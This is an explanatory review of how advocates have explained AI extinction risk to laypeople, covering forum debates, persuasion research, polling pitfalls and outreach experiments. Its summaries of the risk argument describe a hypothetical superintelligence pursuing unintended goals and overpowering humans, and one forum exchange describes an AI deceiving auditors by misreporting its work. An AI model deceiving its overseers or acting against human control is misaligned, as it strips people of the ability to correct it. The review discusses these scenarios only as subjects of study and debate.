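# Explaining AI catastrophe and the singularity to lay audiences: the evidence on conversation, mass outreach and expert endorsement

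## What has to be explained, and the early dispute over how to spread it

Since the 2000s, a small community of researchers, writers and donors has argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Its members have disagreed about how to tell everyone else, mostly a lay audience (people with no professional or long-standing involvement in AI or AI safety). They can talk to laypeople one at a time, reach them through mass media, or try to win over experts and leaders first.

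The singularity is a hypothesised period of very rapid change that begins when machines become able to improve their own intelligence. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Much of the early dispute took place on LessWrong, a discussion forum that the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Much of it concerned the Singularity Institute, a small charity Yudkowsky had co-founded, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

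### The chain of claims

A newcomer has to follow four claims: machines may surpass humans at every kind of thinking that matters, they may then improve themselves quickly, they may pursue goals their makers did not intend, and people may be unable to stop them.

The worry that machines will surpass people is much older than computers. Muehlhauser (2012) quoted the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, who feared in *Darwin among the Machines* that machines would replace people as the dominant agents on the planet and wanted every machine destroyed. The blogger Scott Alexander summarized the modern version in *Tumblr on MIRI* (Slate Star Codex, 2014). He wrote that a few key insights could very quickly lead to computers so much smarter than people that their decisions would determine almost everything about the future, and that these computers might have arbitrary or insane goals.

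In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, spelled out the case at more length, in six steps, before criticising it. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and will act to maximise the score. Its intelligence will let it reshape the world to do so, and humans will not be able to stop it. The scoring rule must therefore match what humans want. Without great care it will not, because what humans value is a tiny subset of what is possible. So somebody needs a theory of safe goals before the first such machine exists.

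This version has no separate step for fast self-improvement, which Karnofsky discussed only as a reply that supporters tended to make. Leaving it out probably matters little, since self-improvement mainly shortens the time people would have to notice a problem and react.

The conclusion depends on all four claims, so moderate doubts add up. A listener who gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the conclusion about a 24% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). People also disagree about whether 24%, or 2%, is enough to act on. One LessWrong member argued in 2009 that with stakes this high, any non-trivial probability would be enough. Karnofsky rejected the extreme form of that argument, in which even an infinitesimal chance justifies a donation, and noted that prominent people at the institute seemed to reject it too.

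### Where listeners drop off

Experiments testing which claims people reject came later. The evidence from these years is anecdotal but fairly specific, and most of it comes from forum members describing themselves and their friends.

Some people accepted that an AI catastrophe was possible but were not persuaded that it was likely or near. In a reply to Roko's *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet* (2009), a commenter called derekz discussed a paper that another member had found convincing. The paper argued that people wrongly expect an AI to resemble a person, that a self-improving AI might become capable faster than anyone expects, that it could wipe out humanity as a side effect, and that careful construction might prevent this. derekz found these points reasonable and thought most people would probably agree, but could not see how a set of "mights" led to a probability. To support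 the idea that the danger was close, the paper offered an analogy with nuclear chain reactions, the observation that breakthroughs arrive unpredictably, and the suggestion that the ingredients might already exist. derekz asked for a figure, even one as rough as a 1% chance in 20 years, and the reasoning behind it. Another commenter accepted that AI could be a complete disaster but did not expect it within a lifetime, and compared worrying about it in 2009 to worrying about global warming in 1862.

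Karnofsky did not accept the claim about goals. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it does not try to get anyone to take it. Karnofsky called software like this a "tool", in contrast to an "agent", which carries out whatever action scores highest, and he thought that very powerful AI could stay a tool. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten had a simpler doubt of the same kind. Animals want to reproduce because evolution favoured genes that replicate, so why would an AI want to? The reply added a step the commenter had not been given, which is that an AI pursuing almost any goal would have reason to gather power and might copy itself as a means to that.

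People who knew the field disputed the claim that nobody could stop the machine. In a 2013 thread, a commenter who worked on general AI complained that too many writers treated "superhuman" as meaning all-powerful. The commenter argued that any AI is still a computation that uses measurable resources, so auditors could catch it deceiving them by comparing the work it reports with the resources it uses. Another member replied that deception was only part of the problem, because a machine could satisfy every written constraint and still destroy something the constraints were meant to protect.

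Some people accepted every step of the argument and then did nothing. In *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet*, one member recounted that a roommate agreed AI risk was a big deal but didn't connect it to their own charitable work. A friend was terrified and asked how anyone could go on living normally, then decided that since one person had little chance of making a difference, it was better to forget the conversation.

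Films complicated this, because Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* series, had already made the idea of AI killing everyone familiar. derekz grouped it with meteor strikes and alien invasions. Another member complained that once a fictional version becomes famous, anyone who raises the real possibility looks like a fan who has confused the two. Alexander was less worried. He thought the scenario had almost nothing to do with Skynet, but that Slate Star Codex readers could use the image if it helped them, since everyone else did anyway.

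### Inferential distance

Several of these failures fit the idea of inferential distance, which LessWrong members used constantly. It is the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the conclusion. LessWrong's *Inferential Distance* uses the example of explaining evolution to a physicist, which is easy because physicists already recognize "it's the simplest explanation" as a strong argument. To someone without that training, the phrase sounds like a mildly interesting remark.

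Yudkowsky (2007), in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, argued that people systematically underestimate inferential distance because of how humans evolved. Hunter-gatherers lived in bands of at most 200 people who shared nearly all their background knowledge, so a speaker seldom had to explain more than one new concept at a time. In that setting, he argued, anyone who made a claim without visible support was probably a liar or an idiot. Yudkowsky gave no experimental evidence for this evolutionary explanation, but his practical observation could be right without it. Explainers go back one step when they need to go back two or more, and listeners expect a short path and conclude that the speaker is crazy when they cannot see one.

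The remedy is to build the argument up from something the audience already accepts. Yudkowsky warned that a speaker who instead tells the audience it lacks the background will sound condescending, and one who gives an argument more weight than the audience thinks it deserves will sound like a crank. Someone explaining AI risk therefore has to establish that a highly intelligent system can have worthless goals before using that as a premise. This takes time, so it is hard to do in a short message.

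A weakness of the idea is that explainers can use it to explain away any objection, by saying that the distance was too great. Karnofsky reported that supporters of the institute had dismissed such objections as "layman's misunderstandings", and long suspected that the supporters were right. After many discussions, Karnofsky concluded that the objections were relevant and that the institute had published no clear answer to them. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, or incorrect but not clearly answered in writing.

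### Two routes to a changed mind

Many listeners will never follow the whole argument, but they can still be persuaded. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) describes two routes to a changed attitude. On the central route, people think through the merits of what they have heard and change their attitude if their own thoughts about it are mostly favourable. On the peripheral route, they rely on a simple cue, such as an expert or attractive speaker or the number of arguments.

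How much a person thinks about a message depends on their motivation and ability to do so. People are more motivated when the subject affects them personally, and less able when they are distracted or lack background knowledge. Petty and Cacioppo treated the amount of thinking as a continuum, and noted that even highly motivated listeners may rely on cues if they lack the ability to weigh the arguments. They also held that attitudes formed by weighing arguments last longer, predict behaviour better and are more resistant to counter-argument than attitudes based on cues.

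An earlier experiment shows the mechanism. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) played 145 University of Missouri students a recording arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The researchers varied three things. Students read that the change might come either the following year or in ten years. They heard either strong arguments based on statistics and data or weak ones based on opinion and anecdote. The researchers also attributed the report behind the recording either to a national commission led by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. The scores below are standardised, and higher scores are more favourable to the exam. A comparison group of 18 students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

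| When the exam would start | Arguments | Expert source | High-school class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam was a year away, strong arguments beat weak ones by about 1.1 on average, and the source made a difference of only 0.1. When it was ten years away, the source made a difference of about 0.7 and the arguments 0.3. The groups were small, around 18 students each, and only two ended significantly above the comparison group. Students in both would face the exam themselves and heard strong arguments, which one group believed came from an expert and the other from a schoolchild. When little was at stake, an expert's name produced more agreement than a schoolchild's, but the study does not show that it changed the views students started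 with.

An AI catastrophe that the speaker places decades ahead looks a lot like the exam ten years away, and the unfamiliar concepts also make listeners less able to judge the idea. If the theory is right, most lay listeners of the period would have judged it by who was talking about it and how respectable it seemed.

The theory's broad distinction between arguments and cues seems safe, but predictions about which listeners will use which are less certain. Chaiken (1980) found a similar pattern, in which involved listeners responded to the number of arguments and uninvolved ones to a likable speaker. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann also found it in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, with sports celebrities endorsing a product. Larger replications have tested a related prediction, that people who enjoy effortful thinking respond more to the quality of arguments. FORRT's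 *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that among 2,365 participants strong arguments beat weak ones, but the predicted difference between kinds of people did not appear. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, a later replication with a revised design and 1,219 participants at nine sites, reports that the difference did appear, though it was much smaller than in the original study.

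People who think an argument through don't necessarily judge it fairly, either. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes research in which people's existing beliefs affected how good an argument seemed to them. So even if an explainer gets a listener to think hard about AI, what the listener already believes about computers can still affect their judgment.

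### The forum disputes, 2009 to 2013

Roko's 2009 post was about *Terminator Salvation: Preventing Skynet*, a website Michael Anissimov had set up to take advantage of publicity for a new Terminator film. Roko had talked to many clever people about making AI safe, and almost all of them found some reason to do nothing. Roko suspected that most people follow "the general climate of acceptable opinion" instead of analysing such questions for themselves. Acquaintances who unplugged their phone chargers to save the planet, for example, had picked up a socially accepted habit without working out how little electricity it saved. Roko argued that anyone who wanted to change the world should study how such climates form and try to influence them.

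derekz, who was sympathetic enough to have donated to the institute, disagreed. "Make a convincing case and people will start to be convinced by it," derekz wrote, adding that the believers thought they had already made one and had not. In the terms of Petty and Cacioppo, Roko was describing the peripheral route and derekz the central one. Both could be right about different people. derekz had read the paper in question several times, which is not how most of the public meets an idea.

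Other members doubted that public opinion was the right target. One argued that if mass concern about the environment had mainly led people to unplug their chargers, mass concern about AI might lead to something equally useless. Roko answered that public concern had also led to serious research and government planning on energy. Another member thought that only the few thousand people working on AI needed convincing, and that they must all have heard of the issue by now. But almost nobody in Roko's own AI department had heard of it, and Roko argued that public opinion also mattered because voters choose the politicians who control research money.

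The following year, *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), by a graduate student in pure mathematics, argued that a speaker with low credibility harms the cause. Listeners who find one of a person's claims absurd take everything that person supports less seriously, including the reduction of existential risk, and other people then avoid the subject so as not to be associated with it. The student reported from personal experience that most smart acquaintances who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find Yudkowsky's claims credible. The student blamed statements in which Yudkowsky seemed to rank his own work above nearly everyone else's, and advised donors to withhold money until the institute took more care.

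Carl Shulman, another participant in these discussions, thought that the institute had done some harm of this kind but more good overall. On 24 February 2014 the student added a correction, saying that the post had rested on a "somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the institute, that the concerns were legitimate but mattered less than the student had thought, and that the criticisms did not apply to MIRI as it then stood. The student withdrew the verdict on the institute but not the proposed mechanism, for which the reactions of a handful of mathematicians had always been a weak test.

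The most detailed exchange came in October 2013, in a thread called *MIRI strategy*. A member posting as ColonelMustard could not understand why MIRI had no short, non-technical pamphlet, blog post or video, and argued that producing one should be its top priority. ColonelMustard reasoned that a convincing explanation could reach a million people, while work on a theorem would produce only the theorem. Greater concern would also bring in more money, and each extra person persuaded would be worth something even if the larger effort failed. Persuasion also seemed easy to ColonelMustard, who had come round after about 20 minutes of conversation and claimed to have tested that intelligent outsiders would take the risk seriously "in less than an hour".

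The proposal was for MIRI to write the case in clear English, show it to a few people from the target audience, fix whatever they had trouble with, perhaps compare two versions, and repeat until it stopped improving. Supporters would forward it to everyone they knew only after that. The imagined reader was a management consultant who had never seen LessWrong, or an entrepreneur who had $20 million but knew no mathematics.

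Muehlhauser replied for MIRI that pamphlets work for wells in Africa but would not work for AI risk, because readers would need too much background to follow the argument and the impact was too far away. In the institute's early years, Yudkowsky had appealed to people directly about AI. This attracted people interested in future technology, whose responses to the basic arguments were more or less random. So Yudkowsky wrote long essays on clear thinking and a novel-length piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, which drew in readers who wanted to reason better. In Muehlhauser's experience, these readers were much more likely to do something useful once they heard the case. Muehlhauser was still giving a 25-minute talk at technology companies, but did not yet know how much good it did. MIRI had also once tried a four-page pamphlet, which "accomplished nothing". Muehlhauser gave no print run or measure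 of success, and ColonelMustard fairly objected that one failed pamphlet is little evidence about pamphlets in general.

Somebody then asked whether Muehlhauser had not been converted by a single paragraph from the mathematician I. J. Good, who had described an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Muehlhauser granted that such people exist but thought them rare. To get five "hits", meaning people pushed to useful action, a charity might have to distribute 1,000 pamphlets about wells (a rate of 0.5%) or 100,000 about self-improving AI (0.005%). Both figures are guesses, and Muehlhauser cited no count of pamphlets or recruits for either cause. Muehlhauser allowed that better targeting would raise both the rate and the cost, and giving the fan fiction to people at leading universities and technology companies looked like a cheaper way to find each useful person.

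The two sides were measuring different outcomes. When another member asked what "taking seriously" meant, ColonelMustard described someone who first finds the idea ridiculous, listens to the explanation, begins to accept it, begins to worry, and agrees to look at further reading. Muehlhauser was counting people who go on to do useful work. Conversations could therefore often succeed by ColonelMustard's measure even if pamphlets almost never succeeded by Muehlhauser's. Someone explaining face to face can also see which step has failed and go back to it, and a listener who is a friend may be persuaded partly by the friendship. ColonelMustard's informal test doesn't separate these effects from the force of the argument, so it is weak evidence for what the same words would do on paper.

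One commenter wanted to approach senior academics rather than strangers or potential recruits, now that recent books and a leading AI textbook had begun to mention the danger. The commenter argued that senior academics' support would let junior researchers work on the problem without ruining their careers. Another feared that a bright student at MIT might first hear about AI risk from an opponent of technology making bad arguments, and dismiss it for good. This commenter compared the risk to what had happened with genetically modified food, where exaggerated fears had led self-described sceptics to defend the whole technology. Members who favoured outreach to the public argued that publicity about climate change, however ill-informed, had helped bring about investment in clean energy, and that public worry would force academics to respond. One participant thought the worst result would be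 overreaction followed by a dismissive backlash, which would leave the cause worse off than if it had stayed obscure.

This left three strategies. The first was to find individuals who could follow the whole chain of reasoning and take them through it in conversation or long reading. The second was a public campaign with a short, tested message for millions of people, many of whom would never examine the argument closely. The third was to persuade respected scientists, funders and officials, and rely on their standing to spread the idea. In 2013 MIRI put most of its own effort into technical research. It turned to policy and public outreach only about a decade later, in the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*.

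## How to tell whether a message changed anyone's mind

ColonelMustard and Muehlhauser disagreed about pamphlets partly because they had different outcomes in mind. A message can do well on one outcome and badly on another, so anyone who tests a message has to choose which outcome to measure.

### What a communicator might want to change

A campaign about AI risk could aim at any of six outcomes. One is salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares about or votes on, as distinct from what they believe about it.

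| Outcome | How a researcher could measure it |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Ask how much the person has heard about the argument that AI could cause extinction |
| Estimated probability | Ask how likely the person thinks this is, by a stated date |
| Concern | Ask how much the person worries about it |
| Support for a policy | Ask whether the person would back a particular measure, such as a pause in AI development |
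| Salience | Ask an open question about the most important issues and see whether AI comes up |
| Action | Record whether the person donates, contacts a politician or changes career |

The list runs roughly from easy to hard, but people don't have to move through it in order. Someone can support a pause because they worry about jobs and still think there is no chance of extinction.

In American polls from April 2023, the level of concern about AI varied widely with the question asked. The polling company YouGov found that 46% of adult citizens were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. The research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that only 28% of adults worried at least a fair amount about AI in their daily lives. It also estimated that 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and that 4% considered AI the most likely cause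 of extinction. Yet 51% supported a pause on some AI research. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people who call themselves "concerned" may mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. When the Existential Risk Observatory let people name threats in their own words, about 7% of US respondents mentioned AI, according to a later report by Rethink Priorities.

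Those polls compare levels of opinion, not the effects of a message. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, measured several such effects in one experiment, which tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer raised belief in it the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. An exercise that provoked negative emotions increased the share of people willing to post climate information by 12.1 percentage points.

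None of the 11 messages increased action, which meant doing a tedious number-checking task to pay for real trees, and several reduced it. Those several also took the longest to complete, so participants may have run out of time. When the researchers adjusted for this, five other messages appeared to increase action. The experiment doesn't prove that persuasion never leads to action, but anyone who had measured only the willingness to post would have badly overestimated what the messages achieved.

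Other climate studies found similar gaps. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) gave some of 1,654 American parents a letter that appeared to come from a future person or their own future child. The letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on policy support or donations. In *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, one message about social norms raised policy support without raising belief. In *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024), liberals believed more strongly in climate change and supported more policy than conservatives, but did not do detectably more of the tree-planting task.

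### Asking people whether they changed

Asking an audience afterwards whether a talk or film changed their minds is easy but unreliable, because people often report their opinion rather than how it changed. Graham and Coppock showed this in *Asking About Attitude Change* (2021). During Alabama's 2017 Senate race, a pollster asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely. Graham and Coppock argued that these voters meant they supported Moore despite the allegations.

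One study tested whether people can report how information changes their views, using a profile of Tony Cornish, a Minnesota Republican little known outside his district. Some participants read a version that included an accusation of sexual harassment, then said how it affected their support. Among Democrats, 87% said it made them less likely to support Cornish, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. Other participants were randomly assigned to read the profile with or without the accusation, then rated their support on a seven-point scale. In this comparison, the accusation lowered support by about two points among Republicans and almost not at all among Democrats, although the self-reports had suggested a larger effect among Democrats.

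Asking people for their current view, and then what their view would have been without the information, reduced the error but did not remove it. By this method, Republicans reported a loss of 1.1 points and Democrats 0.5. The four corrections in *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* do not change the paper's conclusions. In a separate experiment in SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change*, when asked directly, 39% of people said they had become more concerned about COVID, compared with 17% by the two-question method.

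Barari et al. (2025) noted that the bias usually favours what people already think, so supporters say they have become more supportive and opponents say they have become more opposed. A film about AI risk will therefore appear to work well on an audience that was already worried.

### Asking before and after

It is better to ask people for their views twice. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that did this at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk based on his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put objections to Soares for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly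 severe and permanent if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine moved up, six moved down and the rest stayed the same. People who had heard only a little about the subject moved up by 12 points on average. The median rose by 20 points, but the middle ranges were 20 points wide, so it had to move by that much or not at all.

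The study had no comparable group of people who didn't attend. This matters less than it would in a study lasting months, because little else was likely to change anyone's mind about AI in an hour. Three other problems are more serious.

One problem is self-selection, meaning that the people who choose to take part differ from everyone else. Before Soares spoke, the median audience member put the risk at 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The results may not apply to people who would never go to such a talk.

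Another is dropout. About 180 people attended, 129 completed the first survey, and 40 of those did not complete the second. If those 40 had not moved at all, the average rise would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. If the talk had irritated them and they had moved down by 14 points on average, there would have been no rise. Dropout can also change who is left in a longer study. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) tried to persuade each other about existential risks. A commenter on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who remained were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs.

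The remaining problem is that people may have given the answers they thought Soares would like. Kestin and Soares acknowledged this, though they thought anonymity helped somewhat. They also calculated that their data were 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move up than if they were equally likely to move up or down. This makes chance a poor explanation, but the ratio would be just as high if people had moved up out of politeness to the speaker.

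### Adding a control group and a follow-up

In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random who gets the message. They might send an article about AI risk to half the participants and an unrelated article to the other half, the control group, and then ask everyone the same questions. On average the two halves start with the same opinions, and any news that breaks during the study affects both, so the difference between their average answers estimates the treatment effect, meaning the average effect of the message. Self-selection can still limit who the result applies to, but it no longer creates a false effect.

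Researchers can also ask the questions before people see the message. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* describes a long-standing worry that this reveals the study's purpose or makes people stick to their first answer. It also describes an influential study which found that asking beforehand makes estimates considerably more precise. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) combines the two approaches: participants answered questions, read one of several packets about AI, and answered again. One packet, called "Doomsday", contained articles about severe risks to society. The researchers included it to check that a single reading session could change answers by a detectable amount.

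Participants may guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. A control group does not fully solve this problem, known as demand effects, because people who read about AI catastrophe can guess more easily than people who read about something else. The evidence from online studies is fairly reassuring. For *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2018), Mummolo and Peterson repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected. This had no detectable effect on the results, and even paying people to give the expected answer made no detectable difference on average.

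In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) estimated bounds on demand effects that averaged 0.13 standard deviations across 11 classic tasks, which they considered modest. On a yes-or-no question to which 40% of people say yes, that is about six percentage points. Demand effects could therefore, in principle, account for all of a two- or three-point shift in opinion after a message. However, a later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concluded that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

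*Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, discusses another possible explanation for the reassuring results, which is that online participants don't notice enough to work out what the researchers want. If so, they are probably missing much of the message too. The online results are also weak evidence about live events, where the speaker is in the room.

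Finally, the effect may decay as people forget the message or hear other things. If Petty and Cacioppo are right, this is especially likely when people relied on cues rather than the arguments. A survey taken five minutes after the message can't detect decay, so researchers have to question both the message group and the control group again weeks or months later. Some people will not reply, so researchers also need to check that the two groups lost similar numbers and kinds of people.

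### Wording and answer format

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2024, with about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read an argument, and estimated again. Some typed a number, some used a slider, and some clicked a button showing a range.

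People who answered with buttons gave substantially lower probabilities than people who used a slider, even before reading anything. The researchers suspected that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. People using the slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice on a slider. The arguments raised the average by only about 1.3 points, so a researcher who changed the format halfway through could easily mistake the effect of the new format for persuasion.

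Participants also rated how compelling each argument was. AI Impacts included a dummy argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third for how compelling participants found it, but third from last for raising their probabilities. One reader, commenting on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, said the dummy argument was a good argument about music. So asking people whether they found a message compelling is a poor substitute for measuring what they believe.

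People can give far lower estimates when asked for odds instead of percentages. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement discussed a public survey in which estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million when people answered in odds. They disagreed about how much of the drop came from the odds format and how much from the examples of very unlikely events that people saw alongside it.

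The wording of a poll question can matter less than one might expect. In early April 2023, YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause of at least six months, "citing fears of the 'profound risks to society and humanity'", and asked whether they supported a pause on some kinds of AI development. The question gave no opposing view, and 69% said yes. After criticism, YouGov randomly gave 1,000 new respondents one of three versions. Support was 57% with no mention of the letter, 61% with the original wording, and 60% when the question also quoted critics of the letter. Support under the original wording was eight points lower in the second poll than in the first, a larger difference than between any two versions in the second poll. Rethink Priorities found 51% support after writing that "some" technology leaders had signed and that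 others disagreed, but it also used a different sample, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

### How many people an experiment needs

Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers send a message about AI risk to 400 people and an unrelated message to another 400. Afterwards 46% of the first group are concerned, against 40% of the control group. The estimated effect is 6 points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance from one such experiment to the next, is

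√(0.46 × 0.54 / 400 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 400) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about −1 to 13 points. The message might have had no effect, backfired slightly, or worked twice as well as it seemed to. The same calculation for YouGov's three wordings, with about 333 people each, gives an interval of roughly −3 to 11 points for the effect of mentioning the letter. YouGov's conclusion that wording had little effect reasonably describes its results, but the test was too small to rule out a fairly large effect.

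Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

16 × p × (1 − p) / d²,

where p is the share who would be concerned without the message and d is the size of the effect. With p at 0.40 and an effect of 2 points, this comes to 16 × 0.24 / 0.0004, or 9,600 people per group. A 6-point effect needs about 1,070. The invented study, with 400 per group, had only about a 40% chance of detecting a true effect of 6 points.

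Small studies also overstate the effects they detect. With 400 people per group, a difference must be about 7 points for its confidence interval to exclude zero. If the true effect is 2 points, every study of that size that finds a clear benefit will overstate it at least threefold, and campaigns are most likely to publicise those studies.

Asking the questions before the message as well as after it can greatly reduce the number of participants an experiment needs. If the correlation between people's earlier and later answers is 0.8, the number falls by 64%, from 9,600 per group to about 3,500. A follow-up raises it again, since an experiment that loses half its participants has to recruit twice as many. Recruiting more people doesn't fix demand effects or a misleading question.

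### A checklist for claims that outreach works

- Which outcome moved: awareness, probability, concern, policy support, salience or action?
- Did the researchers measure opinions, or ask people whether their opinions had changed?
- Did they have a control group, and did chance decide who was in it?
- Who chose to take part, and how many left before the end?
- Could participants tell what answer the researcher or speaker wanted?
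- Did the wording and answer format stay the same, and would another reasonable version give a similar result?
- How wide is the 95% interval, and does it include zero?
- Did anyone ask again weeks or months later?

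## Choosing which argument to make and how to frame it

People who warn about AI disagree about whether to open with extinction, jobs or children, and those who warn of extinction use different arguments for why it could happen. Only a few experiments have compared these choices, and several were small.

### Comparing one argument with another

Scott Alexander ran an early test in 2016 on about 3,600 readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, and reported it in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. The last digit of each reader's birth date determined which of five essays they read. Four made the case for AI risk: an article from the explainer site Wait But Why, a draft FAQ by Alexander, and pieces by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth was a placebo by Sean Carroll about whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure whose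 essay they had read.

Readers then rated their overall concern about AI risk from 1 to 10. Concern rose by an average of 0.5 points, and people who read about AI ended up more concerned than the placebo group. The differences among the four AI essays were too small to distinguish from chance, but one essay could still have been noticeably better than another. Each essay had roughly 725 readers. Assuming a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, which is typical for such a scale, Alexander could not have detected a gap between two essays of less than a quarter of a point, or half the average rise in concern.

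About half the participants also answered questions before reading. Alexander asked how likely each step of the argument was, again from 1 to 10.

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Human-level AI becomes superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity | 6.4 | 6.8 |
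| A hostile superintelligence defeats humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Readers were most doubtful that human-level AI would arrive this century and that it would become superintelligent within a year. Alexander found this encouraging, because the argument doesn't strictly need either claim. The answers about timing are a decade old and predate chatbots, so they are a poor guide to what listeners doubt now.

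The essays emphasised different steps, but none was clearly better at raising belief in any particular step. Alexander suggested that people who became more worried in general may have raised all their answers together, though the data were too noisy to be sure. If he is right, writing more about a step that readers doubt won't necessarily persuade them of it.

These readers were unusually familiar with the debate. About 60% said they knew it fairly well, and only about 2% had never heard of it. The 38% who knew it only a little moved by 0.8 points, which was not clearly different from everyone else's shift. One commenter suspected that some readers were being polite, and wondered whether the result would hold if somebody "less beloved" than Alexander ran the study. Among the 65% who came back a month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained.

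Cantor's essay did only slightly worse on average than the others, though Cantor estimated that it was a fifth as long. In the comments, one reader reported giving up at a passage that assumed readers would expect a clever AI to see that making paperclips is a stupid goal. The reader had never expected this and felt patronised. Cantor replied that most newcomers probably do expect it. Both may be right, and answering an objection that some readers have will sometimes insult others.

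AI Impacts compared shorter arguments in its 2024 polls, giving each participant one to read. Its *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets them out as premises. One of them, "competent non-aligned agents", is close to the case Karnofsky summarised in 2012. The list also includes counterarguments, such as that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals.

Those counterarguments mattered a lot. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk, seven raised it and 12 didn't change it. Many of those who lowered it also said they found the argument fairly compelling. The researchers then removed the counterarguments, and in the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, which produced the average rise of about 1.3 points.

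If people were equally likely to move in either direction, a split of 21 to seven would occur about once in 80 tries, and the later split of 20% to 15% about once in 17. So the evidence that people moved down with counterarguments is a little better than the evidence that they moved up without them. But the people who saw counterarguments were in different rounds of polling from those who didn't, and they weren't randomly assigned to those rounds, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

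A commenter suggested following each counterargument with a reply. AI Impacts didn't try this, but the Harvard audience heard Soares answer Kestin's objections and still raised its estimates. This is only weak evidence that people can hear objections without losing confidence in the argument, because that audience was very different from a sample of online survey-takers.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people gaining catastrophic tools or change coming too fast. Arguments about AI as a new and hostile kind of agent came next, and an appeal to expert opinion came last. It included the claim that experts put substantial credence, such as 5%, on extinction. The average participant had started at 24%, so the 5% figure may have lowered people's estimates towards it. Only about 45 people read each argument, so another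 poll could easily produce a different order.

### Extinction or nearer harms

The larger dispute is over whether to lead with extinction at all. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argued against it in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They take catastrophic risk seriously and want regulation to reduce it, but they think talk of extinction will not get the public to demand that regulation.

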